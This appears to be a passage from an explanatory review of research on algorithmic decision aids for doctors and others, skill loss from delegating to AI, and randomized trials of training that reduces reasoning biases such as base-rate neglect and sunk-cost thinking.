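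So far the algorithm has had an exact record of the doctor's beliefs. If the record is inexact, the damage depends on whether the mistake changes which tests the algorithm chooses. In the single-patient example, test 1 becomes worth using once the doctor's belief falls below 0.6. The doctor's actual belief is 0.8. If the record says 0.7, the algorithm still leaves test 1 out and nothing changes. If it says 0.5, the algorithm includes test 1 and the error rises from 0.0925 to 0.2525. An algorithm that ignored the doctor's beliefs would also include test 1. In general, Noti and colleagues prove that the lost accuracy cannot exceed the errors in the scores of the tests that the algorithm wrongly included or left out.

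Misjudging how fast the doctor learns matters most when the doctor starts far from the truth. Suppose δ = 0.8 and the designer expects the doctor to learn test 1 at once, but each use removes only a tenth of the doctor's misjudgement. The algorithm will include the test, which then adds about 0.71 to the total error, compared with 0.45 if the doctor had never used it.

The algorithm's weights may be wrong too. Because the doctor makes the predictions and learns from experience, these mistakes affect the patient only through a poor choice of tests, whereas a mistaken recommendation could affect the patient directly. That protection depends on the doctor learning the truth from experience.

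### When the facts are related

The result that one set of tests can serve throughout depends on test results being unrelated, but real ones are often related. Infections, for example, tend to raise both temperature and white-cell count. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) models a doctor who sees only one of two related results, guesses the other from it, and then applies a possibly wrong belief to the guess. A doctor who is always shown the same test keeps using that belief without ever correcting it.

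They solve a case with two equally important tests, of which the doctor can use one per patient. Showing the same test every time is best only if the correlation between the two is below

√((1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ/α²))

where each use divides the doctor's misjudgement by α. With α = 1.1 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.62. With δ = 0.99 it is about 0.23, so a patient designer should alternate the tests even when they are only weakly related. More generally, Guan and colleagues prove that the best plan varies the tests for a while and then settles on one set.

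In their simulations, the best plan's total error was 93% of the best fixed plan's at a correlation of 0.5, and 53% at 0.99. They also prove that a fixed plan can do arbitrarily badly, using an extreme case in which one early look at a test would permanently correct a serious misjudgement. These results strengthen the argument for teaching early, but finding the best plan becomes computationally difficult when there are many tests. Rough inputs may be good enough, at least in a case with two tests, where misestimating one input by 50% reduced performance by at most 19%.

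### Simplification and manipulation

An algorithm that leaves out test 1 withholds the most informative result because the doctor would misread it. Noti and colleagues ask whether this simplifies the problem or manipulates the doctor, and they find no formal difference, since in both cases the algorithm gives up information to suit a person's limits. Weather apps similarly show humidity, which most people can interpret, instead of the dew point, which better indicates how uncomfortable the air feels, and few people would object. The researchers suggest that stakes affect how people see such choices, giving the example of an algorithm that leads a doctor to order costly or invasive tests when more informative ones are available.

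The model also assumes that the designer and the doctor both want an accurate prediction. Suppose instead that a clinic earns money from treatment and doctors treat whenever the estimated risk passes some threshold. The clinic would earn more if its adviser showed test 1 whenever the result is high, because this doctor raises the estimate by 0.8 when 0.3 is right. Counting omissions would not detect this manipulation, because the adviser is showing the most informative fact. Noti and colleagues note that decisions with a threshold raise this worry, and leave them for later work.

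Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that picks out a few facts for each case, such as lines in a job application. The facts are true, but a designer with other aims could still deceive by omission. How much the highlighting helps depends largely on whether readers ask why they are seeing a particular fact. Suppose each case has a minor fact worth 0 or 1 and a major one worth 0 or 9, all four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one. It shows the minor fact when exactly one of the two is zero, and the major fact otherwise. A reader who knows this rule can always work out the hidden fact. A reader who takes the highlighted fact at face value estimates the total with an average squared error of 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm had always shown the major fact. Guo and Spiess recommend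 designing for readers who take facts at face value.

They tested this on survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, with a simulated reader who took the facts at face value and judged each home's features and value. On a scale where a reader with no information scores 1, the error was 0.39 with the same ten facts for every home, 0.16 with ten facts chosen for each home, and 0.24 with all 43 facts. The result in favour of leaving facts out is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm had each home's recorded value and could pick facts that would lead the reader to it. A real adviser would have to estimate the value first, and if the estimate were wrong, the same method would steer the reader to the wrong figure using only true facts.

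As with withheld advice, it matters whether the doctor has agreed to the selection and can look at the rest. Neither model includes a doctor who suspects that the algorithm is withholding something and discounts its selections, which Noti and colleagues leave for future research.

### When people hand over the whole task

In these models the person still makes every prediction, so using the adviser is also a form of practice. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study people who hand whole tasks to an AI. A person has a skill θ and delegates a share p of the tasks, both between 0 and 1, and the AI has a fixed skill s. Two equations describe how they change:

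change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − s)²]

In the first equation, independent work builds skill and delegation erodes it, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, people delegate more when the AI makes smaller errors than they do and less when it makes larger ones, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

From almost every starting point, people end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and having lost the skill. When the AI's skill is s = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person whose skill is also 0.5 is at the tipping point when delegating a third of the tasks. A person who delegates slightly more eventually loses the skill, and one who delegates slightly less becomes fully skilled. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the tipping point for the same person falls to 11% of the tasks or lower. Huang and Vishnoi prove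 that, in general, a better AI enlarges the range of starting points from which people lose the skill.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI may gain from delegating at first but will eventually perform worse than if they had never used it. Much of this follows from the assumption that anyone who keeps practising alone eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. On tasks where even experts do worse than the AI, delegation could remain more accurate, but people would become less able to check the AI or work without it. Experiments have measured some such losses, though Huang and Vishnoi present their model as qualitative and did not fit it to data.

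The model also suggests that people keep their skill from a wider range of starting points if they cut back quickly on using the AI once their own work turns out better, or if delegating carries a penalty that reflects the value of practice. A hospital could add such a penalty by asking doctors to record their own estimate before they can see the AI's.

### What a model can and cannot show

In Noti and colleagues' model, neither fitting the advice to the person nor training the person is always better, even when the designer wants only accurate predictions. The better choice depends on how far the person's beliefs are from the truth, how fast the person learns and how long they will use the adviser. The model cannot provide these quantities for real doctors, and the numbers in the example are invented.

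The model's most doubtful assumption is that people who use a fact often enough end up weighing it correctly. Noti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned through repeated use of an algorithm. But doctors often don't find out whether a prediction was right, and experts in several fields keep their biases after years of practice. If the doctor's belief about test 1 never fell below 0.6, no value of δ would justify including test 1, because it would do harm for every patient.

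The algorithm's options are also very limited. It has the correct weights from the start, but it never shows the doctor that test 1 should have a weight of 0.3, and it never calculates the risk from the results. If it displayed the risk and the doctor accepted that figure, the error would be zero for the first patient. The model therefore applies best where the doctor has reasons not to simply adopt the algorithm's figure, such as having examined the patient.

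Finally, the total error covers only decisions made with the adviser, so it doesn't count how well a doctor decides alone. A designer who cares about unaided performance would have to measure it and add it to the objective. Huang and Vishnoi suggest occasionally giving people randomly chosen tasks without AI and tracking their scores over time.

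## Randomized trials of training against reasoning errors

The choice between adapting advice and teaching depends partly on how much a lesson can change the way someone judges. Researchers have tested this in dozens of randomized trials of debiasing training, which is teaching meant to reduce one or more named biases. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 such trials with students, 10,941 participants in all. They combined 160 results from 41 of the trials. Trained students committed fewer biases than students in the control groups, with an effect size of g = 0.26 and a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.39. (The letter g marks a version of d that corrects for small samples.)

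That is a small effect. If scores are normally distributed, about 60% of trained people (56% to 65% across the interval) score above the average untrained person, compared with 50% if training did nothing. On a test where untrained students average 50 points with a standard deviation of 20, trained students would average about 55.

Training reduced some biases much less than others. Swaryandini and colleagues single out the representativeness heuristic, or judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about the review, two of the researchers add that confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for one's existing beliefs, hardly changed. Overconfidence responded well when the training included good feedback.

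The true average may be lower than 0.26. All 54 trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in their design or reporting could have distorted their results. Swaryandini and colleagues also found some risk of publication bias. If trials that find no effect are less likely to be published, the average of the published ones is too high.

### Games and videos

Some single lessons have produced much larger gains than this average. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared an hour-long computer game with a 30-minute video in two experiments. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, paid for the work and chose six biases that it thought affected analysts.

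The first experiment covered three of them: confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers). In the game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgements on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased their judgements were and answers practice questions with immediate feedback. The video defines the same biases, shows actors committing them and suggests remedies, such as looking for alternative explanations. The second experiment used a new game and video on anchoring (staying too close to the first number one considers), social projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) and representativeness.

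In Pittsburgh, 481 people completed the training session, and 388 of them took a follow-up test online. The table shows how much their bias scores fell from their starting levels.

| | Right after training | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

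For the game in the first experiment, Morewedge and colleagues report a d of 1.68 right after training and 1.11 eight weeks later. These numbers are not comparable with 0.26. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so part of the improvement may come from taking a similar test twice. Their d also divides the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes instead of the usual standard deviation of their scores, which gives a larger number whenever first and second scores correlate above 0.5.

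The lack of an untrained group also makes the evidence for transfer harder to interpret. The researchers measured confirmation bias in six ways, only three of which the game covered. Right after the game, people had improved as much on the three it left out (d = 0.79) as on the three it covered (d = 0.78). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.65 on the measures it left out and 0.24 on those it covered, although the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for starting scores. Players may have learned something general about testing their beliefs, but they would also have improved on both sets if they had simply become used to the questions.

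*Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) added the missing comparison with an untrained group for the second game and video. It randomly divided 277 people in Boston into four groups, one of which received no training and only took a five-minute break between the two tests. The untrained group improved by a d of 0.38, the video group by 1.52 and the players by 2.00, all calculated from individual changes as before. On the second test, each trained group scored higher than the untrained group by a d of more than 1.27. Taking the test twice therefore explains only a small part of the gain, at least when the second test comes immediately after training.

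The scoring explains some of the rest. One type of question on social projection asked people to rate themselves on a trait and then rate a stranger. Someone who rated their own adventurousness at 6 out of 7 earned 0.4 of a point by guessing 4 for the stranger, and a full point by guessing 1. A person who concluded from the game that others are always different would have scored perfectly on these questions without judging anyone more accurately. On many anchoring questions, people also earned full marks by overshooting the correct answer in the direction away from the anchor.

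The representativeness questions do not have this problem, because each has a correct answer in logic or statistics. Each trained group beat the untrained group on them by a d of more than 1.34, which is surprisingly large for a bias that Swaryandini and colleagues list among the hardest to overcome. A likely reason is that the training closely matched the test. In the game, for example, players used small and large catches to judge which of two species of fish was more common in a lake, and the test contained questions with the same structure about other subjects. Students have a much harder task when a classroom lesson describes the bias and leaves them to recognise such questions for themselves.

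### Explaining the logic of a problem

A much shorter method is to explain why the tempting answer to a problem is wrong. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, asked whether this changes people's first intuition or only helps them correct it afterwards. The distinction matters for Kahneman's objection that the world gives people no cue to stop and reason, because people whose first answer is right do not need a cue.

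Their first study used problems like this one: a group contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and one person, picked at random, is brave. Is this person more likely to be a businessman or a fireman? Many people say fireman, overlooking the base rate as in the disease test. There are 249 times as many businessmen, so "fireman" would be the better answer only if firemen were more than 249 times as likely as businessmen to be brave. Their second study used the conjunction fallacy. Emery, 30, has studied robotics and likes AI, and people must say whether he is more likely to be a cashier or a cashier and a computer hacker. Most people choose cashier and hacker, but cashier is more likely because it includes every cashier who is also a hacker.

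Participants answered each problem twice. They had three seconds for the first answer (five for the conjunction problems) while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, which left them little chance to reflect. Then they saw the problem again and had unlimited time. Between the two halves of the test, everyone solved three practice problems. After each one, the trained group read a short explanation giving the right answer, the usual wrong answer and the reason, while the control group read nothing. The lesson took less than five minutes, and about 100 people took part in each study online. The table gives the share of correct answers on problems where the stereotype suggests the wrong answer.

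| | Fast answer, before | Fast answer, after | Considered answer, before | Considered answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, trained | 27% | 75% | 54% | 86% |
| Base rates, control | 40% | 46% | 60% | 70% |
| Conjunction, trained | 16% | 60% | 5% | 63% |
| Conjunction, control | 15% | 18% | 10% | 14% |

Most of the improvement was already there in the fast answers, so the explanations had changed what came to mind first. Boissin and colleagues also tested problems on which the stereotype and the numbers agree. Trained people still did well on those, which suggests they had not just learned to pick the option that felt wrong. However, about 12% of the trained group kept giving wrong answers to the base-rate problems, and 35% to the conjunction problems.

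Two months later, the researchers invited the trained groups back. On base-rate problems, 81% of their considered answers were correct, compared with 53% before training and 87% right after it. On conjunction problems, the figure was 34%, compared with 5% before training and 63% right after it. People kept between half and four fifths of their original gain, depending on the type of problem and answer. A second lesson brought them back to their earlier peak but no higher. No control group was invited back, and the control group in the first study had gained 10 points on considered answers from repetition alone, so the lasting effect on base rates is probably somewhat smaller than it appears.

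The skill did not transfer to other kinds of problem. Training on base rates did not improve answers to conjunction problems or to trick questions such as what place you are in after passing the car in fifth place (the answer is fifth). Training on conjunctions likewise helped only with conjunction problems. Boissin and colleagues note that they had not designed the lesson for transfer, and that other methods, such as comparing analogous problems, might achieve it. They also suggest giving people a set of short lessons on the problems they meet most often. Each lesson would take only five minutes, but someone would have to know in advance which problems to cover.

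A five-minute explanation can hardly teach probability from scratch. Boissin and colleagues conclude that people already knew the relevant principle and needed to have it pointed out. The disease test problem is harder because people who know that the illness is rare still need a method to reach the answer of 8%.

### Teaching people to turn probabilities into counts

The usual method, described earlier, is to have the learner imagine 1,000 people and sort them into groups. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two versions of a computer tutorial. One taught people to translate probabilities into counts, and the other taught them to insert the probabilities into Bayes' rule. The people who learned to use counts did better, most clearly on later tests.

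Other trials have had more mixed results. Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, taught 113 students to solve the mammography problem with Bayes's theorem, a table, a grid or a tree. The four groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson, but four weeks later those who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the others. Two other studies compared courses based on counts with courses based on probabilities. One found a large advantage for counts and the other found none.

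Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, ran a larger and more careful comparison, randomly assigning 515 students of law and medicine to one of four computer courses of about half an hour each, or to no course. One course taught counts alone. Another taught the probability tree found in school textbooks, without counts. The other two combined counts with a drawing, either a double tree or a unit square. Every test question gave percentages, as a laboratory report would, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point of the correct value.

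A double tree for the mammography problem starts with 1,000 women and splits them into 10 who are ill and 990 who are healthy. The next row splits the ill women into 8 who test positive and 2 who test negative, and the healthy women into 95 who test positive and 895 who test negative. The row below that combines these groups into 103 positive tests and 897 negative ones, so the learner can see that 8 of the 103 women who test positive are ill. A unit square shows the same groups as rectangles whose areas are proportional to their sizes.

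The table gives the share of correct answers that the researchers' statistical model estimates for a student with average school grades in mathematics.

| Course | Before | Right after | About 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| School probability tree | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Counts alone | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with counts | 15% | 54% | 33% |
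| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

This trial is stronger than most because it had an untrained group, it tested people twice after the course, and all 515 students took every test (they were paid only if they did). The untrained group's scores rose by 11 points just from seeing the questions again. If repetition helped Feufel and colleagues' medical students by a similar amount, it would account for less than half of their 28-point rise on the question in percentages.

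Only about a quarter of untrained people answer correctly even when the question gives the counts, and these students had to convert to counts themselves. The training method made a large difference. Eight weeks later, students who had learned the double tree had kept 42 points of their 57-point gain. Those who had learned counts alone had kept 19 points of 41, and about 10 of those 19 would have come from repetition anyway.

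Students' notes from the tests help to explain the gap. After eight weeks, half of the double-tree group still drew a double tree with counts, but only 22% of the unit-square group drew a unit square, which is hard to sketch when a disease affects 1 person in 200. The school tree was easy to remember, and 78% still drew it, but this did not keep their answers correct. Students with better mathematics grades generally learned more from the courses, but with the double tree, weaker and stronger students gained about equally right after training. The choice of diagram may therefore affect whether training mostly helps people who are already ahead.

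### Watching other people decide

Each person in the fourth group of the Boston experiment watched an anonymous participant play the whole game, live on their own screen. The watchers' bias scores fell by a d of 1.86, close to the players' 2.00, and on the second test they did better than the video group by a d of 0.49. The player's performance made no difference to how much the watcher learned.

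The improvement may have come from the explanations in the game, all of which the watchers also saw. Yoon and colleagues separated the effects of watching and explanation in two online experiments with 896 and 494 people. Participants guessed the weight of a household object, such as a teapot, from a picture and its dimensions, then saw another person's guess and could revise their own. After ten objects, some read a paragraph on why the average of two guesses tends to be more accurate than one guess. Some watched a five-minute recording of someone averaging the guesses on a calculator, some did both, and the rest went straight on to ten more objects.

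In the first experiment, people who only watched the recording used the averaging rule more than the untrained group did (d = 0.54). Adding the recording to the paragraph also improved on the paragraph alone (d = 0.56). The paragraph had the larger effect overall, although it took much less time to produce. The second experiment gave similar results for the same two comparisons (d = 0.82 and 0.52). Both lessons also made people give more weight to the other person's guess.

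Whether that made them more accurate depended on the advice. In the first experiment, the other person's guess was a typical one from earlier participants. In the second, an algorithm chose the guess so that averaging would always give almost exactly the true weight. If someone guessed 6 pounds for a 4-pound teapot, the algorithm gave the "other participant" a guess of about 2. With this rigged advice, watching the recording and reading the paragraph each improved accuracy.

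Averaging two estimates works well when both people have similar skill, but not when a doctor averages a guess of 75% with the correct 8%. Training people to use advice therefore has to include a way to judge how good the adviser is. A short lesson that raises reliance on every adviser by the same amount will help with some advisers and do harm with others.

### What the stronger training has in common

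In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out four strategies for reducing bias: warning people that a bias exists, telling them which way it pushes their judgement, giving them feedback on their own answers, and adding coaching to that feedback. Videos and lectures mostly use the first two, whereas the games use all four. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* reports that games outperformed lectures, and that students learned most when they made decisions and immediately found out where they had gone wrong. In a University of Queensland statement (2025), the researchers explain that people tend to remember the times they were right, so they learn little about their errors without feedback. They also found that training on several biases together worked better than training on one. The trials they compared differed in many other ways, such as length and the students' ages, so these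 comparisons are weaker evidence than a trial that varies one feature at a time.

Knowing about a bias helps a little. In Boston, the people who became better at recognising biases also reduced their own more. Recognition isn't enough, though. In both Pittsburgh experiments, people who had watched the video were better at naming biases right after the training than people who had played the game (69 points to 59 in the first experiment), but they committed more of them.

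The case for practice with personal feedback is weaker than it first appears. The game lasted twice as long as the video and taught rules of logic and statistics that the video left out, so its length or content, rather than the feedback, could explain its advantage. People who watched someone else play did nearly as well as the players, though they received no feedback on their own answers. Boissin and colleagues deliberately gave no feedback, to avoid making people feel judged, and obtained large gains by explaining the typical mistake. In the weight-guessing experiments, everyone learned the true weight after every object, but people who had been taught the averaging rule used it more than untrained people did. Feedback probably helps people most when they also have a rule to apply.

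A rule taught in training has to be simple enough to reconstruct weeks later without notes. Half of the students who learned the double tree could do this. The rule also seems to need concrete cases, such as a brave businessman or somebody working out an average on a calculator. People may benefit further from catching themselves in the error. *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* (2025) describes a trial with 1,026 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Those who did an exercise on their own bias later reported fewer false memories of invented political news. The effect was somewhat stronger among those who experienced the bias during the exercise, but it also appeared among those who did not.

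### Time, similarity and knowing about the test

Most of these trials tested people in the same session as the training. Those that tested people again did so within a few months, and part of the gain had usually faded by then. None of them measured what remains after a year, the period that would matter to a hospital deciding whether to send its doctors on a course.

The later tests also resembled the lessons. Two of the six questions in Steib and colleagues' final test had appeared in both earlier tests. Their students also had to solve a problem from the other profession, with law students working on a medical test, for example, but the wording and the calculation were the same. Boissin and colleagues looked for transfer to less similar problems and found none.

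The participants also knew that researchers were testing their reasoning. They had signed up for a study, usually for money, and faced a series of puzzles with the lesson fresh in mind. That situation cued them to use the training, and according to Kahneman, the world does not provide such a cue. Even eight weeks later, an email with a link to a test reminds people of the training, so these experiments cannot show whether a doctor on a busy ward would draw a double tree.

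The evidence also comes from a narrow set of people, mostly students and paid volunteers. *Overcoming cognitive biases to develop students' critical thinking skills* (2026), which describes a trial with 92 fifth-graders, notes that researchers have mostly studied this kind of teaching with older students. Evidence is also lacking in some of the professions where errors do the most harm. Researchers most often propose education and training to reduce bias in emergency care outside hospitals, but *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025), a review of that literature, found no study that measured their effect.

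Researchers can test training more rigorously by giving people a realistic task without telling them it is related to the training, as Sellier and colleagues did with business students, or by teaching critical thinking for a whole semester and testing the students well after it ends.

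## Whether the effects of training last and reach real decisions

Kahneman doubted that people use their training when nothing prompts them to. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Business students in Paris worked on a case in an ordinary class, without knowing it was connected to a training game their school offered.

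### A racing decision in a business class

The business school HEC Paris offered the missing-neighbour game from the first Pittsburgh experiment free to 318 students on three graduate programmes, and all but two volunteered. The game took 80 to 100 minutes, and each student picked a session from a 20-day schedule. Each programme also set the case in one of its courses, without listing it on the syllabus. By then, some students had played the game and others had not. After leaving out 26 students who might have known the case, the researchers compared 182 trained students with 108 untrained ones.

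In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to start a race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large and certain cost, while racing pays well unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperature at past races in which the engine failed, and it suggests no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without a failure. The student has to compare the two to see that engines almost always fail in the cold, and this race will start in the cold. The case is based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Confirmation bias can lead someone who already leans towards racing to look at the first graph, find nothing alarming and stop there.

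Among untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of trained students. The gap is 13.4 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 24), so if the game caused the whole difference, it changed the decision of about one trained student in seven or eight.

Two figures for this result have been published. The abstract of the accepted manuscript, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, gave the reduction in trained students' likelihood of racing as 29%, and the first published version repeated it. The abstract on the journal's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19%, which is correct because the 13.4-point difference is 18.6% of the untrained students' 72.2%. The manuscript and the published article contain the same two percentages, 58.8% and 72.2%, so the journal corrected only the calculation. It is unclear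 how the researchers reached 29%, because none of the usual ways of comparing the two percentages produces it. The old number still appears elsewhere, including in the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* and the researchers' own account for general readers, *Rewiring decision-making* (2024).

The students also had to justify their decisions in writing. Two coders who did not know which students had played the game counted the arguments. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) and about as many against it. This fits the idea that the game made them less inclined to look for support for their first impression, although people may write down reasons they thought of after deciding.

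### How far the racing result can be trusted

The students chose their own dates, so the two groups may have differed before anyone played. Trained students scored higher on a three-question test of whether people see past a tempting wrong answer (2.44 against 2.18). The game may have raised their scores, or more reflective students may have signed up earlier. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for scores on that test, grades, gender, work experience and command of English. They also compared only students who played shortly before the case with those who played shortly after it, who should be more alike. The gap grew from 25 points among students who played within three days of the case to 36 points among those who played within one day. This makes selection a less likely explanation, but the one-day comparison has only 50 students and an interval of 6 to 54 points.

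Whether the effect lasted is less certain. Of the students who had played at most 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that the effect had not weakened. But the second group had only 57 students, and the 9-point difference between it and the untrained students could also be due to chance. The article's percentages also imply that 48% of the students who had played in the three days before the case chose to race, compared with about 63% of those who had played earlier, so some of the benefit may have faded within days.

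Another problem is that students with long delays are compared mostly with untrained students from other courses, who had other teachers. The sessions ran for only 20 days, so a 43-day delay was possible only in a course that set the case weeks after the last session. By then, the only untrained students in that course were those who had missed their session.

Withdrawing was also the cautious choice, and the game made students less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that confidence did not explain the effect. But the study had no second case in which racing was the right answer, which was needed to tell whether students had read the evidence better or just become more cautious.

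Training had a smaller effect on the racing case than on the questionnaires the same students completed. Trained students did better than untrained ones by a d of 0.50 on a scale for the bias blind spot and 0.63 on one for the fundamental attribution error, both of which the researchers also used to test the game in the laboratory. By a standard conversion, the difference in the racing case is a d of about 0.33. Pittsburgh players had improved by 1.68 on the full set of laboratory tests, though by the more generous measure. The effect seems to shrink as the task looks less like the training, and in the racing case it is close to the average of 0.26 in the 2025 meta-analysis.

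Sellier and colleagues describe their study as a single field experiment that needs replication. The case was also a classroom exercise, with no real car or sponsor's money involved.

### A semester of critical thinking

The game lasted less than two hours, whereas a university course gives a teacher several months. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) examines the effects of one such course. Florida State University, where Bishop teaches, describes the paper as the first peer-reviewed study to show a lasting reduction in biases from a critical thinking course.

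The course taught five rules alongside other material.

- Do not infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one (regression to the mean).
- Do not count money or effort that is gone for good as a reason to carry on (sunk costs).
- Do not judge an option without considering the best alternative (opportunity costs).
- Do not expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out (the gambler's fallacy).

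The training had two phases. In the first, which Bishop and colleagues call commitment, the teacher started with a case so easy that students stated the rule themselves. In one case, somebody eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Most students objected, and they agreed in front of the class that a correlation is not enough to show cause. In the case for opportunity costs, a person who may take one of three envelopes finds $5 in the first and keeps it without looking in the others. The students then learned a rhyme for each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

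In the second phase, recognition, students spend the rest of the semester on problems that look different but follow the same rules. Whether the death penalty deters murder and whether an exercise plan works are both questions about cause, but students tend to answer the first from their politics and the second from their own experience. When a student misses the rule, the teacher points back to the easy case ("Isn't this like the 3 envelope problem?"), and the student has to reconcile the answer with an earlier public commitment. The teacher mixes problems for different rules, so students can't tell from the day's topic which rule to use. This phase directly addresses Kahneman's objection because it trains people to notice for themselves when a rule applies.

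The researchers compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 students in three other introductory philosophy classes at the same university. At the start and end of the semester, all the students read short arguments and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In the sunk-cost question, a man has paid a non-refundable $500 deposit on a beach house but now realises he would enjoy the mountains far more, and students rated how much reason the deposit gave him to go to the beach. Lower scores are better in every row of the table.

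| Question | Trained, start | Trained, end | Others, start | Others, end | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.53 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Regression to the mean | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.74 | 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Opportunity costs | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.38 | 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Correlation and cause | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 0.18 |

The trained students improved a great deal on four of the questions, and the untrained students did not. The gambler's fallacy question, about a coin that has come up heads 15 times in 20 tosses, gave no significant result. Bishop and colleagues think it was too easy, because both groups started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to improve.

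The researchers also asked two extra questions that described good arguments, a check that the racing study lacked. In one, the crime rate in a country falls by 3% after a new law, while in similar countries without the law it falls by only 1%. Students who had learned to doubt everything would have rated these arguments lower too. The trained students' ratings fell by about 0.2 on each, a change that chance could explain.

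Sixteen months after the course, the researchers invited everyone by email to take a new test and offered a $10 gift certificate for completing it. The test covered the same rules with new stories. In a story about sunk costs, a country had fought a neighbour for four years over an island, and the students judged whether the lives and money already lost were a reason to continue. Of the 94 people who replied, 28 had taken the critical thinking classes.

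| Question | Trained, after 16 months | Others, after 16 months | Published d | Gap on this test alone, as a d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 1.86 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Opportunity costs | 2.32 | 4.95 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Regression to the mean | 3.18 | 4.25 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Correlation and cause | 3.39 | 4.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The published effects, 0.83 to 1.06, come from an analysis of all three tests together, so they include part of the gain at the end of the course. The last column leaves that gain out by dividing the gap between the groups on the later test by the standard deviation of the scores. Most of these gaps are at least as large as the published effects. The exception is regression to the mean, where the gap among these 94 people had shrunk from 2.8 points at the end of the course to 1.1. There was again no significant effect on the gambler's fallacy.

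Bishop and colleagues ran an earlier version with 147 trained students and 248 others. The pattern was the same up to 19 weeks after the course, including on new questions, but this version did not include the good arguments as a check.

### Why these effects are so large

An effect of 1 or 2 is far above the average of 0.26 that Swaryandini and colleagues found. The length of the course is probably not the main reason for the difference, since an introductory psychology course cited by Bishop and colleagues taught students for a semester to tell correlation from cause and produced smaller effects, of 0.48 and 0.60.

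The match between the course and the test probably matters more. The test had one question per rule, always in the same format, and the trained students had spent months practising exactly those rules. Sunk costs suit this kind of test especially well because the rule is a flat prohibition, whereas Bayes' rule has no such shortcut. Anyone who recognises a sunk-cost situation and remembers the rhyme will answer 1, while an untrained person may answer 5 or 6. The average of 0.26 includes biases that barely respond to teaching, and in many of its trials people had a single lesson.

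Some of the gain may also come from students learning how the teacher reads a question. In the opportunity-cost question, students decide whether losing $50,000 on a contract is a reason not to sign it. Under the rule, this is a weak reason at best, because the alternatives might be worse. But most people will sensibly assume that they could decline and lose nothing. An untrained student who answers 6 may be relying on that assumption, much as Gigerenzer's heart patient draws a conclusion from the doctor's wording. The trained students had learned not to assume that declining would leave them no worse off.

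The design also leaves room for other explanations. Students chose their courses, so those in critical thinking may have been more motivated to learn this material. The groups' almost identical starting scores make it unlikely that one was better at reasoning, but they don't rule out a difference in motivation. The teacher of the trained classes was also one of the researchers who wrote the test. With only one question per bias, the quirks of each question matter a lot. For example, the untrained students at the follow-up scored 5.38 on the beach house and 4.17 on the war, with no teaching in between.

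About a quarter of each group answered the follow-up, but the 28 trained people who did may have been those who liked or remembered the course best. The email and the familiar scale of 1 to 7 would also have reminded them of the class. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that any test of transfer takes place in a context that may remind people of the lesson.

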